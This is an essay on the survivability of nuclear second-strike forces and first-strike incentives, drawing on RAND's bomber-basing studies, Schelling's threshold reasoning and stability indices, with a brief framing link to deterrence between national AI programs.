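# Publicly Known Survivability of Nuclear Second-Strike Forces and the Incentive to Strike First

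## What is a survivable second-strike force, and why were such forces built?

A survivable second-strike force is a nuclear force that could absorb the worst plausible attack and still do unacceptable damage to the attacker. The United States set out to build one in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union followed. During that work, American strategists came to the counterintuitive view that a weapon the enemy cannot destroy may make both sides safer, because it removes the point of attacking first. Some writers now ask whether the same holds for an AI program, meaning a state's or its companies' effort to build the most advanced AI, including the data centers, chips, staff and models. They ask because others have proposed that states keep one another in check by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and that threat would not work against a program nobody could sabotage.

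### First strikes, preemption and prevention

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the rival's weapons before the rival can use them. A second strike is retaliation with the forces that survive a first strike. Counterforce means aiming at the rival's weapons and command system rather than its cities. An attacker who hopes to escape retaliation has to aim this way, since bombing cities leaves the rival's bombers able to retaliate.

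A state can deter an attacker by convincing it that the attack will fail (denial) or that unacceptable harm will follow (punishment). Nuclear retaliation is a form of punishment. The concrete around a missile works by denial, because it makes an attack on that missile likely to fail and so preserves the means to retaliate.

Preemption and prevention are two easily confused motives for attacking first. A state acts preemptively when it attacks because it believes its rival is about to attack. On 5 June 1967, for example, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Egypt had moved troops into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and Israeli leaders expected war very soon. Historians still argue over whether Egypt would have attacked, but Israel's belief that it would is enough to make this preemption. A state acts preventively when no attack is imminent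 but it attacks because it expects its rival to grow more dangerous later. When Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, Iraq had no nuclear weapon and was not preparing to attack, but Israel's government feared that Iraq might have nuclear weapons some years later.

A government considering preemption compares going first with going second in a war it thinks is coming anyway, while one considering preventive war compares fighting now with facing a stronger rival later. Protecting a retaliatory force directly reduces the incentive to preempt, since going first gains little if the other side can still retaliate in full. Its effect on the incentive for preventive war is less certain, because a rival that sees shelters being built may conclude that an attack would work now but not once they are finished.

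### From Brodie to the bomber bases

The idea of protecting the retaliatory force is nearly as old as the atomic bomb. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors. In *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) argued that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. A state that must fear it gains little by destroying its opponent's cities some hours or days before losing its own. Retaliation did not have to be certain, because a good chance of it, or even a belief that there was a good chance, would be enough. Brodie concluded that the first step in American security was to guarantee the ability to retaliate in kind. The military establishment had so far existed to win wars, he wrote, but "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

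Brodie also described a force that would be separate from the rest of the country, with its own communications. It would be spread over many large reservations, with its bombs and their carriers hidden and, where possible, underground. Its commander would have authority to act once he had established that atomic bombs were hitting the country, because the supreme command might by then be dead or cut off. Brodie thought that reducing vulnerability in this way would also reduce the temptation to attack.

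Brodie's essay did not look closely at how an enemy might attack the retaliatory force itself. He thought it unlikely that any aggressor could count on destroying all of it in the first strike, and he imagined troops attacking the launching sites to destroy what remained. He assumed cities were the natural target for atomic bombs, and American military planners assumed much the same into the 1950s (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009, *Nuclear Heuristics*). A strategist interviewed by WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, later caricatured the early literature as a scenario in which country A strikes country B's cities at nine o'clock and B strikes A's cities three hours later, with bombers that are always still available.

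The correction came from a routine logistics study. In May 1951 RAND, a California research institute that worked for the Air Force, asked the mathematical logician Albert Wohlstetter to study where the Strategic Air Command, which operated the American bombers, should put its overseas bases. The force planned for 1956 consisted mainly of about 1,600 medium jet bombers with a combat radius of 1,750 nautical miles. Bases in the United States were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from the industrial heart of the Soviet Union, so the plan was to keep most of the bombers on 30 bases at home in peacetime and move them to about 70 overseas bases once war began.

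Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) calculated in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* that a single mass strike by Soviet bombers, using 120 atomic bombs against the Strategic Air Command, could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of its medium bombers at home. If the crews had enough warning to fly the aircraft away, the loss fell below 20 per cent. Aircraft at the projected overseas bases would be more vulnerable. Five out of six of those bases lay within 100 miles of the sea, warning would be too short for evacuation, and a small number of bombs would be enough to destroy most of the aircraft that had survived at home and moved forward.

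Their remedy was to keep the bombers in the United States, behind a radar network, and to use the overseas bases only for refueling, so that an aircraft would spend only two or three hours at a base near enemy territory. They found that a campaign against the same targets would cost more than three times as much if the bombers refueled entirely in the air. The recommendation also relied on measuring the cost of each bomber that survived to fight, rather than each bomber bought. In one comparison, spending on shelters, radar and other defenses raised the cost per bomber bought by 30 per cent but lowered the cost per surviving bomber by 35 per cent. According to Zarate and Sokolski, the Air Force had accepted the main conclusion by late 1953, based on an earlier version of the study and several months of briefings. They also credit Wohlstetter's team with coining the terms "first strike" and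 "second strike".

A second RAND study, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), modelled a Soviet attack flown at low altitude to avoid radar. The Soviet Union launched 148 bombers and set off 102 bombs over their targets, and the United States was expected to lose 95 per cent of its aircraft. The average warning was about half an hour. These results came from map exercises, and American estimates in those years of future Soviet bomber production later proved much too high. The finding depends on those estimates less than one might expect, because the raid used only about a fifth of the estimated Soviet force, and some two thirds of the aircraft were an older type flying one way. The analysts were assessing what the Soviet Union could do, and did not think that an attack was coming.

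RAND therefore concluded that a Soviet attacker facing a large but unprotected American force "could win if and only if he struck first", so the force would invite the attack it was meant to deter. The analysts doubted that the United States could make up for vulnerable bombers by preempting, because a democracy decides on war slowly and after wide consultation, and would probably lose the advantage of surprise. They argued that preventive war would not solve the problem either, because the United States would still need protected bombers to hold the enemy off while it prepared. They estimated that protection would cost roughly 5 per cent of planned spending on the Strategic Air Command and its defense. They added that the Soviet Union could protect its own force just as well, and they regarded the possibility of protection as the most important element of stability in the military situation.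 Thomas Schelling later modeled this idea formally.

### Why owning bombs did not deter by itself

The RAND studies were secret, but *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) presented the argument publicly. It was written a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Most informed people then believed that two nuclear powers deterred each other more or less automatically, including Winston Churchill and the physicist P. M. S. Blackett. The diplomat George Kennan called American worry about surprise attack obsessive.

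In his reply, Wohlstetter examined an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that aggression would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. The example is persuasive only because the reader assumes that the ten bombs will reach their targets. Wohlstetter answered that even if the ten bombers were at ten separate places, in shelters that could survive anywhere outside the lip of the bomb crater, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack directed at it. Matching the enemy's arsenal was therefore the wrong aim. Even one outmoded atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft could destroy a great many modern jets if they were parked together.

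To strike back, a force had to get over six hurdles:

1. **Peacetime operation.** The force must run for years at a bearable cost, without accidents or false alarms that could start a war.
2. **Survival.** Enough of it must come through the enemy's attack.
3. **Decision and communication.** Leaders must decide to retaliate and get the order to the weapons, perhaps with their command centers gone and their radio jammed.
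4. **Range.** The bombers or missiles need fuel enough to reach enemy territory and complete the mission.
5. **Active defenses.** They must get past fighters and anti-aircraft or anti-missile weapons.
6. **Passive defenses.** They must destroy the target in spite of shelters, dispersal or evacuation. By Wohlstetter's estimate five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people of an unsheltered city of 900,000, while good blast shelters would raise the number needed to about 60.

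A force has to clear every hurdle, so the probabilities multiply. A weapon with a four-in-five chance at each of the five wartime hurdles has only about a one-in-three chance of clearing all five, if the chances are independent. The enemy can also study the force and spend money to raise whichever hurdle the force has the most trouble clearing.

Wohlstetter also doubted that the balance was automatic because not attacking could carry risks of its own. More than 20 million Soviet citizens had died in the Second World War, and the country had recovered. Soviet leaders might be confident of keeping their losses below that figure. If they also faced defeat in a war on their borders, revolt among the satellite states or what looked like preparations for an American attack, a surprise strike could seem the smaller risk. Fear of an American attack is a motive for preemption, while the other two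 are closer to motives for preventive attack.

Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attack. Wohlstetter and RAND disagreed, holding that an attacker is deterred only if the gamble of attacking is worse than its other options. Such judgments can depend heavily on technical facts that the public does not have. For example, Blackett's reassuring 1956 book treated a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile as unlikely, but by 1958 it was common knowledge that the missiles would carry hydrogen bombs.

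### How bombers, silos, mobile launchers and submarines survive

A bomber on alert survives by taking off before the bombs arrive, so its survival depends on how much warning the crew gets and how fast they react. RAND's 1956 study analyzed a hypothetical 1961 raid in which 300 Soviet bombers fly around the Arctic radar line, leaving more than half of the American bases with less than an hour's warning. With no aircraft on alert, slightly more than 30 per cent of the bombers survive, and only a few per cent take off ready to fight. If a third of the force can take off within 15 minutes, nearly all of that third escapes and nearly all of the rest is destroyed. At an hour's notice, no more than 15 per cent of the whole force survives ready for combat. A major advantage of bombers is that they can take off on an ambiguous warning and turn back unless ordered to continue.

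Ballistic missiles shortened the warning of an attack. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, had already concluded that the defenses planned for the 1950s would be entirely ineffective against missiles arriving with essentially no warning. Keeping bombers always in the air would solve the problem, but at enormous expense. In 1956 the average bomber flew 31 hours a month, about 4 per cent of the time, and often without bombs, although many people believed that a third of the force was always in the air.

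Missiles in hardened silos don't need warning to survive an attack. Each sits underground in a concrete and steel shaft built to withstand blast, so an attacker has to land a warhead very close to destroy it. The first American intercontinental missiles were to stand in the open, where a pressure wave of 2 pounds per square inch would wreck them. RAND estimated that 24 Soviet missiles could destroy 80 per cent of a force of 120 grouped in three complexes. Paul Weidlinger, working with the RAND team, designed a silo to withstand 200 pounds per square inch, although engineers had thought that no structure could withstand more than 30 or 40.

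A standard approximation shows what that buys. If *r* is the distance at which an explosion still destroys the target, and *c* is the radius around the aiming point within which half of the missiles land, then the chance that one arriving warhead destroys the target is

P = 1 − 0.5^((r/c)²)

For a one-megaton warhead against parked bombers, *r* is about 4.5 nautical miles. With the *c* of 5 nautical miles that RAND expected of early Soviet missiles, P is 43 per cent, close to RAND's figure of about 40 per cent. Against a silo built to withstand 200 pounds per square inch, *r* is roughly half a nautical mile and P is less than 1 per cent. This protection depends on the enemy's missiles being inaccurate. If *c* also falls to half a nautical mile, P rises to 50 per cent, and two warheads per silo will destroy three silos in four.

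Spreading silos out helps protect them because the attacker must then use at least one warhead on each. Dispersal without shelter is a poor bargain for the defender. Wohlstetter compared the cost of a squadron of heavy bombers and its tankers, perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, with that of the missile that could destroy it, $16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of at least ten to one.

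Mobile launchers, such as those on trucks, survive because the attacker does not know where they are. Wohlstetter objected that constantly moving nuclear weapons along public roads in peacetime raises the risk of accidents, and he expected European governments in particular to find truck caravans of missiles hard to accept. Decentralized control over the scattered weapons added to his concern.

A submarine also moves and hides, but it does not need roads or operate near people's homes. The American program, Polaris, combined a nuclear-powered submarine with a solid-fueled missile that could be fired at short notice. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *George Washington III (SSBN-598)*, the USS *George Washington* was the first submarine to launch a Polaris while submerged, on 20 July 1960. It left Charleston, South Carolina, for the first deterrent patrol on 15 November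 of that year with 16 missiles on board, according to *Navy Commemorates 50th Anniversary Of First SSBN Deterrent Patrol* (Early, 2010). The patrol ended on 21 January 1961, after 66 days under water.

Reactors had removed the limits of fuel and air, so the crew now limited how long a boat could stay at sea. The Navy therefore gave each boat two crews, called Blue and Gold, which took turns. Time's *Polaris Goes to Work* reported that this would let the submarines stay on station almost twice as long. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2021), boats alternated 70-day patrols with 30-day refits, mostly at forward bases such as Holy Loch in Scotland. That cycle kept a boat at sea 70 per cent of the time, though longer overhauls reduced the share for the whole fleet to about two thirds. The Polaris fleet eventually numbered 41 boats, so about 27 were at sea on an ordinary day,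 carrying around 430 missiles.

Strategists came to regard submarines as the safest of these forces because a submarine at sea does not depend on early warning or inaccurate enemy weapons to survive. In 1954 Wohlstetter and colleagues had observed that any defense which leaves bombers on base during an attack depends on limits to the enemy's strength. If the defender doubles the number of bases, the enemy can double the number of bombs. Against submarines, extra warheads are of little use to an attacker who does not know which part of the ocean to aim at. The third of the fleet in port lacks this protection and is as exposed as parked bombers.

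Wohlstetter, writing two years before the first patrol, did not think submarines solved the problem. He rated them highly for surviving an attack but poorly for the third hurdle, getting the order to retaliate through, because an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the stations that send the orders. Their missiles were also small, which left little room for decoys against defenses and made them weak against well-sheltered targets. No system he examined was best at every hurdle, and the United States went on to keep bombers, silo-based missiles and submarines.

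Submarines give leaders more time to decide whether to launch. A missile can't be recalled, so leaders need clearer evidence of an attack before firing one than before sending a bomber, and that evidence takes time to arrive. Bombers on a runway may be destroyed before it does. A submerged submarine is no easier to find an hour after the alarm than it was before, so its crew can wait for the evidence.

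## How does a protected retaliatory force reduce the reason to strike first?

A government that can safely wait for evidence is less likely to start a war by mistake. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) put this idea in mathematical form, asking whether two rational players who both preferred peace could still end up attacking each other. The paper, which became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* (reissued as Schelling, 1980), begins with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and meets an armed burglar.

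The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would gladly let him. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder is about to shoot. He may also think the householder expects him to shoot and will fire for that reason. Each man can repeat this reasoning indefinitely, and every round seems to add a reason to shoot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It can arise between people who have no wish to hurt each other, as long as shooting first is better than shooting second.

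Two nuclear powers may each prefer peace even to a successful surprise attack, but still feel pressure to strike when war looks likely, because each would much rather go first than second. Strategists call the absence of this pressure crisis stability, meaning that neither side gains by striking first, even when war looks likely.

### How much fear justifies an attack?

Suppose a government must either strike now or wait, and its rival will either attack or not. There are four possible outcomes, and each has some value to the government that is choosing:

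| | The rival does not attack | The rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The government waits | W (peace) | S (struck first) |
| The government strikes | F (strikes first) | M (both strike) |

Let p be the chance, in the government's own estimate, that the rival attacks. On average, waiting is worth (1 − p)W + pS and striking is worth (1 − p)F + pM. Striking is therefore better when

p(M − S) > (1 − p)(W − F)

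and solving for p gives the threshold:

p > (W − F) / ((W − F) + (M − S))

W − F is the loss from attacking a rival that would have kept the peace, and M − S is the loss from waiting when the rival was about to attack. The threshold is high when the first loss is much larger than the second. Schelling states the same rule in a footnote, where striking first is the better choice only if the odds of being attacked exceed (W − F)/(M − S).

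These numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. Peace is worth 0, and being struck first is worth −100. The rival's bombers stand in the open, so a surprise attack would destroy nearly all of them, and the few survivors would do limited damage in return (F = −10). If both sides strike, more of the rival's bombers get through (M = −60). A mistaken attack lowers the payoff by 10 and a mistaken wait lowers it by 40, so the threshold is 10/50, or 20%. A government that sees a greater than 20% chance of being attacked does better to attack, even though it would have preferred peace.

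If the rival moves its weapons onto submarines, a first strike brings almost full retaliation (F = −95), and striking at the same moment as the rival is hardly better than being struck first (M = −98). A mistaken attack loses 95 points and a mistaken wait loses only 2, so the threshold is 95/97, or about 0.98. The government would have to be nearly certain that an attack was coming before it had reason to strike.

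Protecting the rival's weapons raises the threshold by making a mistaken attack worse for the attacker and by removing most of the benefit of a correct one. With only the first effect, F would fall to −95 while M stayed at −60, and the threshold would rise only to 0.70.

### Whose weapons have to be protected?

The government's own arsenal was the same in those two cases. Its threshold depends on how well the rival's weapons are protected, because F and M depend on how many of those weapons survive. By protecting its own weapons, the government raises the rival's threshold. The rival then has less to gain from attacking, so the government can lower its estimate of p.

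Suppose American weapons are protected and Soviet weapons are exposed. With the same invented numbers, the Soviet threshold is 0.98 and the American threshold is 0.20. Soviet leaders may well fear an American attack, but they can do little about it by striking first. American leaders could gain by striking first if they expected a Soviet attack, but they have little reason to expect one. This is safer than two exposed forces but less safe than two protected ones, because a faulty radar or a misread troop movement could push the American estimate of the chance of a Soviet attack above 0.20.

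A protected force gives its owner time to check a warning, which also makes the rival less nervous. "Decisions cause war," Schelling (1960) wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, and an accident leads to war only if somebody decides to act on it. A rival that knows the other side can wait to check a strange radar signal has less reason to fear a hasty decision, and can take longer over its own. Schelling applied this to keeping some bombers in the air at all times. Doing so might well cause more accidents, but it could still make an accidental war less likely, because a country with bombers safely in the air is under less pressure to act on an ambiguous warning.

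Some threats that seem useful in peacetime become dangerous in a crisis. The prospect of retaliation deters a rival from attacking, but the damage it would suffer if the other side struck first does not, and may persuade it to attack before that can happen. In the notation above, a better American first-strike force lowers S for Soviet leaders, which lowers their threshold, and also gives them grounds to raise their estimate of p.

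### Does fear feed on itself?

Schelling asked whether repeated rounds of "he thinks that I think" could turn a small suspicion into a large one. In his first model, each player has a known chance of attacking irrationally, perhaps through a mistake or misjudgment. He set the value of peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, being surprised at −0.5 and both sides attacking at 0. The formula above then gives a threshold of 0.5.

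If each player has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, the value of mutual restraint falls from 1 to 0.64. Choosing to attack is worth only 0.4, so neither player chooses it. If one player's chance rises to 80 per cent, the other attacks to forestall him, and the first, expecting this, attacks too. Either both players choose to attack or neither does. As long as both chances of irrational attack stay below the threshold, each player can work out that the other has no reason to attack out of fear, so further rounds of suspicion do not make an attack more likely.

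The result is the same when the players take turns, but the risk then accumulates over the length of the crisis. Suppose the threshold is 20 per cent and the rival has a 5 per cent chance of attacking irrationally each day. Over three days the total risk is 14 per cent, which is below the threshold. Over five days it is 23 per cent, so a government that expects the crisis to last that long has a reason to attack on the first day.

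Schelling got a gradual spiral only in a second model, in which the players adjust their warning systems. A warning system can miss an attacking aircraft or raise an alarm over a seagull. With given equipment, reducing one error increases the other. A frightened government will act on weaker evidence, which raises the chance that it attacks by mistake. Its rival sees the greater danger and lowers its own standard of evidence.

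Whether this process settles depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. If each side raises its chance of a mistaken attack by half a point for every point of increase on the other, an initial rise of one point on one side ends as a rise of 1.33 points there and 0.67 points on the other. The increases settle only if the two reactions, multiplied together, come to less than one, so they do not settle if each side reacts by more than a full point. Protected forces weaken these reactions, because a government that loses little by waiting has little reason to act on poor evidence.

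The historian Benjamin Wilson, who interviewed Schelling about this work late in Schelling's life, traces the second model to the Keynesian economics that Schelling had learned in the 1940s (*Keynes Goes Nuclear*, 2019). In that economics, quantities such as national income and total demand adjust to each other until they settle. Wilson argues that Schelling knew very little in 1958 about how to protect a nuclear force, and that Wohlstetter and others attached the word "stability" to basing policies they had already chosen. RAND's studies of the bomber bases came first, which supports his argument. Wilson's history gives good reason to doubt that a mathematical theory led the United States to protect its forces, but it does not weaken the threshold argument, which depends only on how a government values the four outcomes.

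### How many weapons can one warhead destroy?

F depends on how many of the victim's warheads survive, which depends partly on how many warheads each silo holds. The first intercontinental missiles carried one warhead each. From the 1970s, both superpowers deployed missiles that carried several warheads, each of which could be aimed at a different target.

In a simple example, two sides each have 100 missiles in separate silos, and each missile carries ten warheads, for a total of 1,000 warheads per side. A warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at, so two warheads have a 96 per cent chance. An attacker can aim two warheads at every silo by firing only 20 of its missiles. On average, this destroys 96 silos and leaves the victim with 40 warheads and the attacker with 800.

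If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker has 1,000 warheads to use against 1,000 silos. Aiming two at each silo would take 2,000, so it can aim only one. If it fires them all, it can destroy 800 silos, but it then has no warheads left while the victim still has 200.

The table adds a second version of each case, in which each side also has 300 warheads on submarines at sea that the other side cannot find. All the numbers are illustrative.

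| Force on each side | Warheads the attacker fires | Warheads the victim has left | Warheads the attacker has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles with ten warheads | 200 | 40 | 800 |
| 1,000 missiles with one warhead | 1,000 | 200 | 0 |
| 100 missiles with ten warheads, plus submarines | 200 | 340 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 missiles with one warhead, plus submarines | 1,000 | 500 | 300 |

Forty warheads could still destroy many cities, so even the force in the first row might deter a cautious attacker. But 40 is an average, and there is about a one in sixty chance that none of the missiles survives. With submarines at sea, the victim has at least 300 warheads even if every silo is destroyed.

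Even with submarines at sea, the owner of the ten-warhead missiles could lose 960 warheads to an attack that uses 200, which is a reason to launch the missiles on warning. The United States had submarines at sea in 2010 but still planned to put only one warhead on each of its silo-based missiles. Acton (2013) notes in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* that the stated purpose was to reduce the incentive for either side to strike first.

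### Can stability be measured?

In a RAND study, *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) tried to quantify the incentive to strike first. They compared how badly a country would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike. They considered this a more demanding test of a nuclear force than deterrence. A country could expect striking first to be worse than peace but still better than being attacked.

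Glenn Kent and David Thaler developed the comparison into an index the following year, in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989). For each side they divided the cost of striking first by the cost of being struck first, and then multiplied the two ratios:

Index = (cost to A of striking first / cost to A of being struck first) × (cost to B of striking first / cost to B of being struck first)

The cost includes damage to a side's own country and, with less weight, its failure to damage the other. An index near 1 means neither side gains much by striking first, while an index near 0 means striking first is a large advantage. If only damage to a side's own country counts, the invented numbers used earlier give an index of 0.01 (0.1 × 0.1) for two exposed forces and 0.90 (0.95 × 0.95) for two protected ones.

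In 1988 Kent and colleagues found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the day. They also found that cutting the number of weapons would do little good by itself and might do harm, because the types of weapon and how they were based mattered more than the total. The ten-warhead missiles in the table show how a cut can do harm. If each side cuts its force from 100 missiles to 50, the attacker still needs only a fifth of its warheads, but the victim has 20 warheads left instead of 40.

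The index has no term for p or for the value of peace. It compares one war with another, so two countries get the same score whether they are on good terms or in a severe crisis. It also leaves out the case in which both strike, which affected the threshold a good deal in the example above.

Multiplying the ratios is also a choice, and a different choice gives a different answer. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a university teaching note, uses differences instead of ratios. It subtracts to find the extra damage each side suffers by waiting to strike second, then multiplies the two amounts. If one side's force is protected and the other's is exposed, Kent and Thaler's method gives 0.095, close to the score for two exposed forces. The teaching note's method gives 450, compared with 8,100 for two exposed forces and 25 for two protected ones, so the same situation looks fairly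 stable. The threshold formula suggests that this situation, in which only one side is tempted to strike first, is dangerous, but less so than when both are, because the tempted side has less reason to fear an attack.

Acton points out that analysts concentrated on silos, accuracy and warhead numbers partly because these were easy to count. Emotion, pressure, bad advice and poor communication also affect a decision to strike, but nobody could quantify them. He considers first-strike stability in this technical sense necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability.

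### Protecting weapons before people

Schelling argued that measures against surprise attack should aim at "the safety of weapons rather than the safety of people". A defense with an even chance of saving Chicago from a very large bomb is a poor defense of the city, but around a missile force it might save half the missiles, which might be more than enough to deter an attack.

A weapon that can kill people but cannot hit the enemy's missiles and bombers gives its owner no reason to strike first. Schelling therefore regarded such a weapon as defensive, although its only use is to destroy cities. He compared the arrangement, in which each side can destroy the other's cities, to the old practice of exchanging hostages, except that the people held hostage stay at home.

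Cost was another argument for relying on retaliation. The foreword and other extracts from Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, describe a study he led as an Air Force general in the 1960s for Harold Brown, then head of research at the Pentagon. Kent spent most of a year examining everything that might limit the damage from a Soviet attack, including fallout shelters, air and missile defenses, and weapons to destroy Soviet forces. He concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack, for less money. American policy then shifted toward guaranteeing retaliation.

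Defending cities can even make a first strike more attractive. A missile defense that can stop 100 warheads is of little use against an attack with 1,000, but it could stop all 40 warheads that survive in the first row of the table. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded that nationwide missile defenses on either side would generally erode first-strike stability. They thought a small defense, able to deal with an accidental launch or an attack by a third country, might avoid this.

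### Wanting the rival's weapons to be safe

If each side's restraint depends on the protection of the other side's weapons, a government that does not plan to attack should want its rival's weapons to be safe. It gives up the option of a successful first strike, which it did not intend to use, and the rival has less to fear from it. Schelling compared the two powers to business partners who do not quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

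Schelling applied this reasoning to submarines. The US Navy was urgently looking for better ways to find Soviet submarines. He agreed that it had to look, since the Soviet Union might otherwise discover a method first, but he thought Americans should hope that the problem had no solution.

Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, said something similar in public in 1962. Shapley's (1993) biography of him, *Promise and Power*, describes an interview he gave to the journalist Stewart Alsop soon after the Cuban missile crisis. Alsop had heard that the Soviet Union was hardening its missile sites so that some missiles would survive an American attack, and he asked whether this would soon end American plans for destroying Soviet forces. Alsop reported in the *Saturday Evening Post* that McNamara answered, in effect, "the sooner the better". McNamara said that the United States already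 had a secure second strike, and that once the Soviet Union had one too, "you might have a more stable 'balance of terror'".

The remark caused an outcry, especially on the right. The Air Force had spent more than a decade and billions of dollars developing the ability to destroy Soviet forces, and the secretary of defense seemed to hope it would fail.

McNamara had practical reasons for his view as well as theoretical ones. In June 1962 he announced a strategy of striking Soviet forces and sparing cities. Critics in Moscow and elsewhere asked why the United States would wait for a Soviet attack to strike those forces, since striking first would work best. The Air Force was using the strategy to ask for more missiles and bombers. In July an intelligence review reported that a Soviet attack on American cities could kill 88 million people even with civil defense. It also reported that the Soviet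 Union would harden some of its sites and might build more missile submarines, so the Soviets would gain a second-strike capability whether or not McNamara welcomed it.

In a later interview published by the National Security Archive, McNamara said he had chosen about 1,000 missiles by estimating the Soviet force seven years ahead and working out what the United States would need to retaliate after an attack. He said a first-strike capability "was never our objective". Shapley's account suggests that this was less clear at the time, because the war plan in late 1962 was based on counterforce and the Air Force was using McNamara's strategy to argue for a first-strike posture.

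### When a larger force is safer

Schelling gave an example in which a higher limit on missiles is safer than a lower one, although supporters of disarmament usually assume that fewer weapons mean less danger. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles to survive an attack to deter that attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target.

| Missiles the defender has | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker needs |
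|---|---|---|
| 200 | one half | just over 200 |
| 400 | three quarters | more than 800 |
| 800 | seven eighths | more than 2,400 |

Each time the defender doubles its force, the attacker has to aim one more missile at every target. To reduce a force of N missiles to 100, the attacker needs about N × log₂(N/100) missiles. If both sides have equal forces of more than 200 missiles, neither can reduce the other to 100. Higher limits also make cheating harder. To gain an advantage, a country would have to hide only a few extra missiles when the limit is 200, but more than 1,600 when the limit is 800.

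Schelling warned that the example was too simplified to be a strong argument for an arms race. It assumes the attacker fires all its missiles at once, without seeing which targets have already been hit. It also assumes one warhead per missile, and the result changes completely without that assumption. If every missile carries ten warheads, an attacker needs only a little over 80 missiles to reduce a force of 400 to 100, and two equal forces would be safe from each other only if each had more than 100,000 missiles. A larger force is therefore safer only when the extra weapons add more targets than means of attack.

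Schelling applied this reasoning to arms control in a 1960 essay, reprinted as *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005). He argued that the two superpowers had a common interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, and that this interest did not depend on trust. An agreement might call for more, fewer or different weapons, and it might cost more than no agreement. Some of it might be unwritten. Each side could build forces that were likely to survive an attack and slow to react, and continue only as long as the other did the same.

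Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin developed these ideas in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argued that military technology was a main cause of the danger of war, and that both superpowers were to some extent "trapped" by it. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a later essay on Schelling's thought, many members of the Kennedy administration received the book within weeks of the inauguration.

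The same essay describes a conflict in Schelling's advice. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling recommended that any use of nuclear weapons there should aim to frighten Soviet leaders by raising the risk of general war. Such a policy deliberately raises the rival's estimate of p. If both forces are well protected and the threshold is 0.98, there is a lot of room to do this without provoking a first strike, but at a threshold of 0.20 there is very little. Secure forces may therefore make a general war less likely and, for the same reason, make governments more willing to run risks in a crisis.

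### What the argument takes for granted

The calculation assumes that leaders compare outcomes and choose the better one. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, considered leaders who might strike out of desperation or fatalism. A leader convinced that war is inevitable has in effect set p at 1, so any threshold below 1 is too low to restrain him. Even with the protected force in the example, striking first would save him 2 points.

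Some critics reject the argument more broadly. Wohlstetter himself, writing with Stephen Prowse in 1988, objected to the belief that countries attack each other mainly because they misunderstand each other's intentions. Acton agrees that the main causes of war are political, but replies that supporters of stability never claimed otherwise. Their claim applies once a crisis has become severe for some other reason. This answers the objection but makes the claim a modest one. Protected forces remove one reason to start a war, but a government that wants something badly enough may still start one for another reason. A government considering preventive war, for instance, expects the value of peace to fall over time, while the threshold formula treats that value as fixed.

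Acton adds that a frightened government is more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to try to scare its opponent into backing down than to launch an all-out first strike. Counting surviving warheads does little to help predict that decision.

The argument also assumes that someone will be able to give the order to retaliate. Hermann describes a growing recognition in the early and mid-1980s that a small nuclear attack, or even sabotage or jamming, could disrupt the systems used to command nuclear forces. Suppose the rival's submarines are safe but its command system has only an even chance of working after a first strike, and that without orders the submarines do no more damage than the exposed bombers did. F is then −52.5 and M is −79. The threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.71, so even perfectly hidden weapons would lose much of their effect.

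Finally, the attacker has to believe that retaliation will follow, because every value in the formula is an estimate made by the government considering a strike. Doubt about the victim's will to retaliate lowers the threshold, just as doubt about its command system does. A submarine that the attacker doesn't know about does not raise the threshold.

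## How much about a survivable force must be made public for it to deter?

The attacker's belief can go into the threshold formula directly. Let q be the chance, in the attacker's own estimate, that the other side's weapons would survive. The invented numbers used earlier gave a threshold of 0.20 against exposed bombers and 0.98 against submarines. An attacker who is unsure which of these it faces has a threshold of

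(10 + 85q) / (50 + 47q)

If the submarines are secret, q is 0 and the threshold is 0.20. The threshold rises to 0.71 at q = 0.5 and to 0.94 at q = 0.9. About two thirds of the gain therefore comes from persuading the attacker that the force has an even chance of surviving, so a government does not have to prove everything about its force. The formula also implies that nonexistent submarines deter as well as real ones, as long as the attacker believes they exist.

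*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) illustrates the case of q = 0 with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a device that will destroy all life on earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. The device would work perfectly, but it deters nobody because the Soviet Union has not yet announced it.

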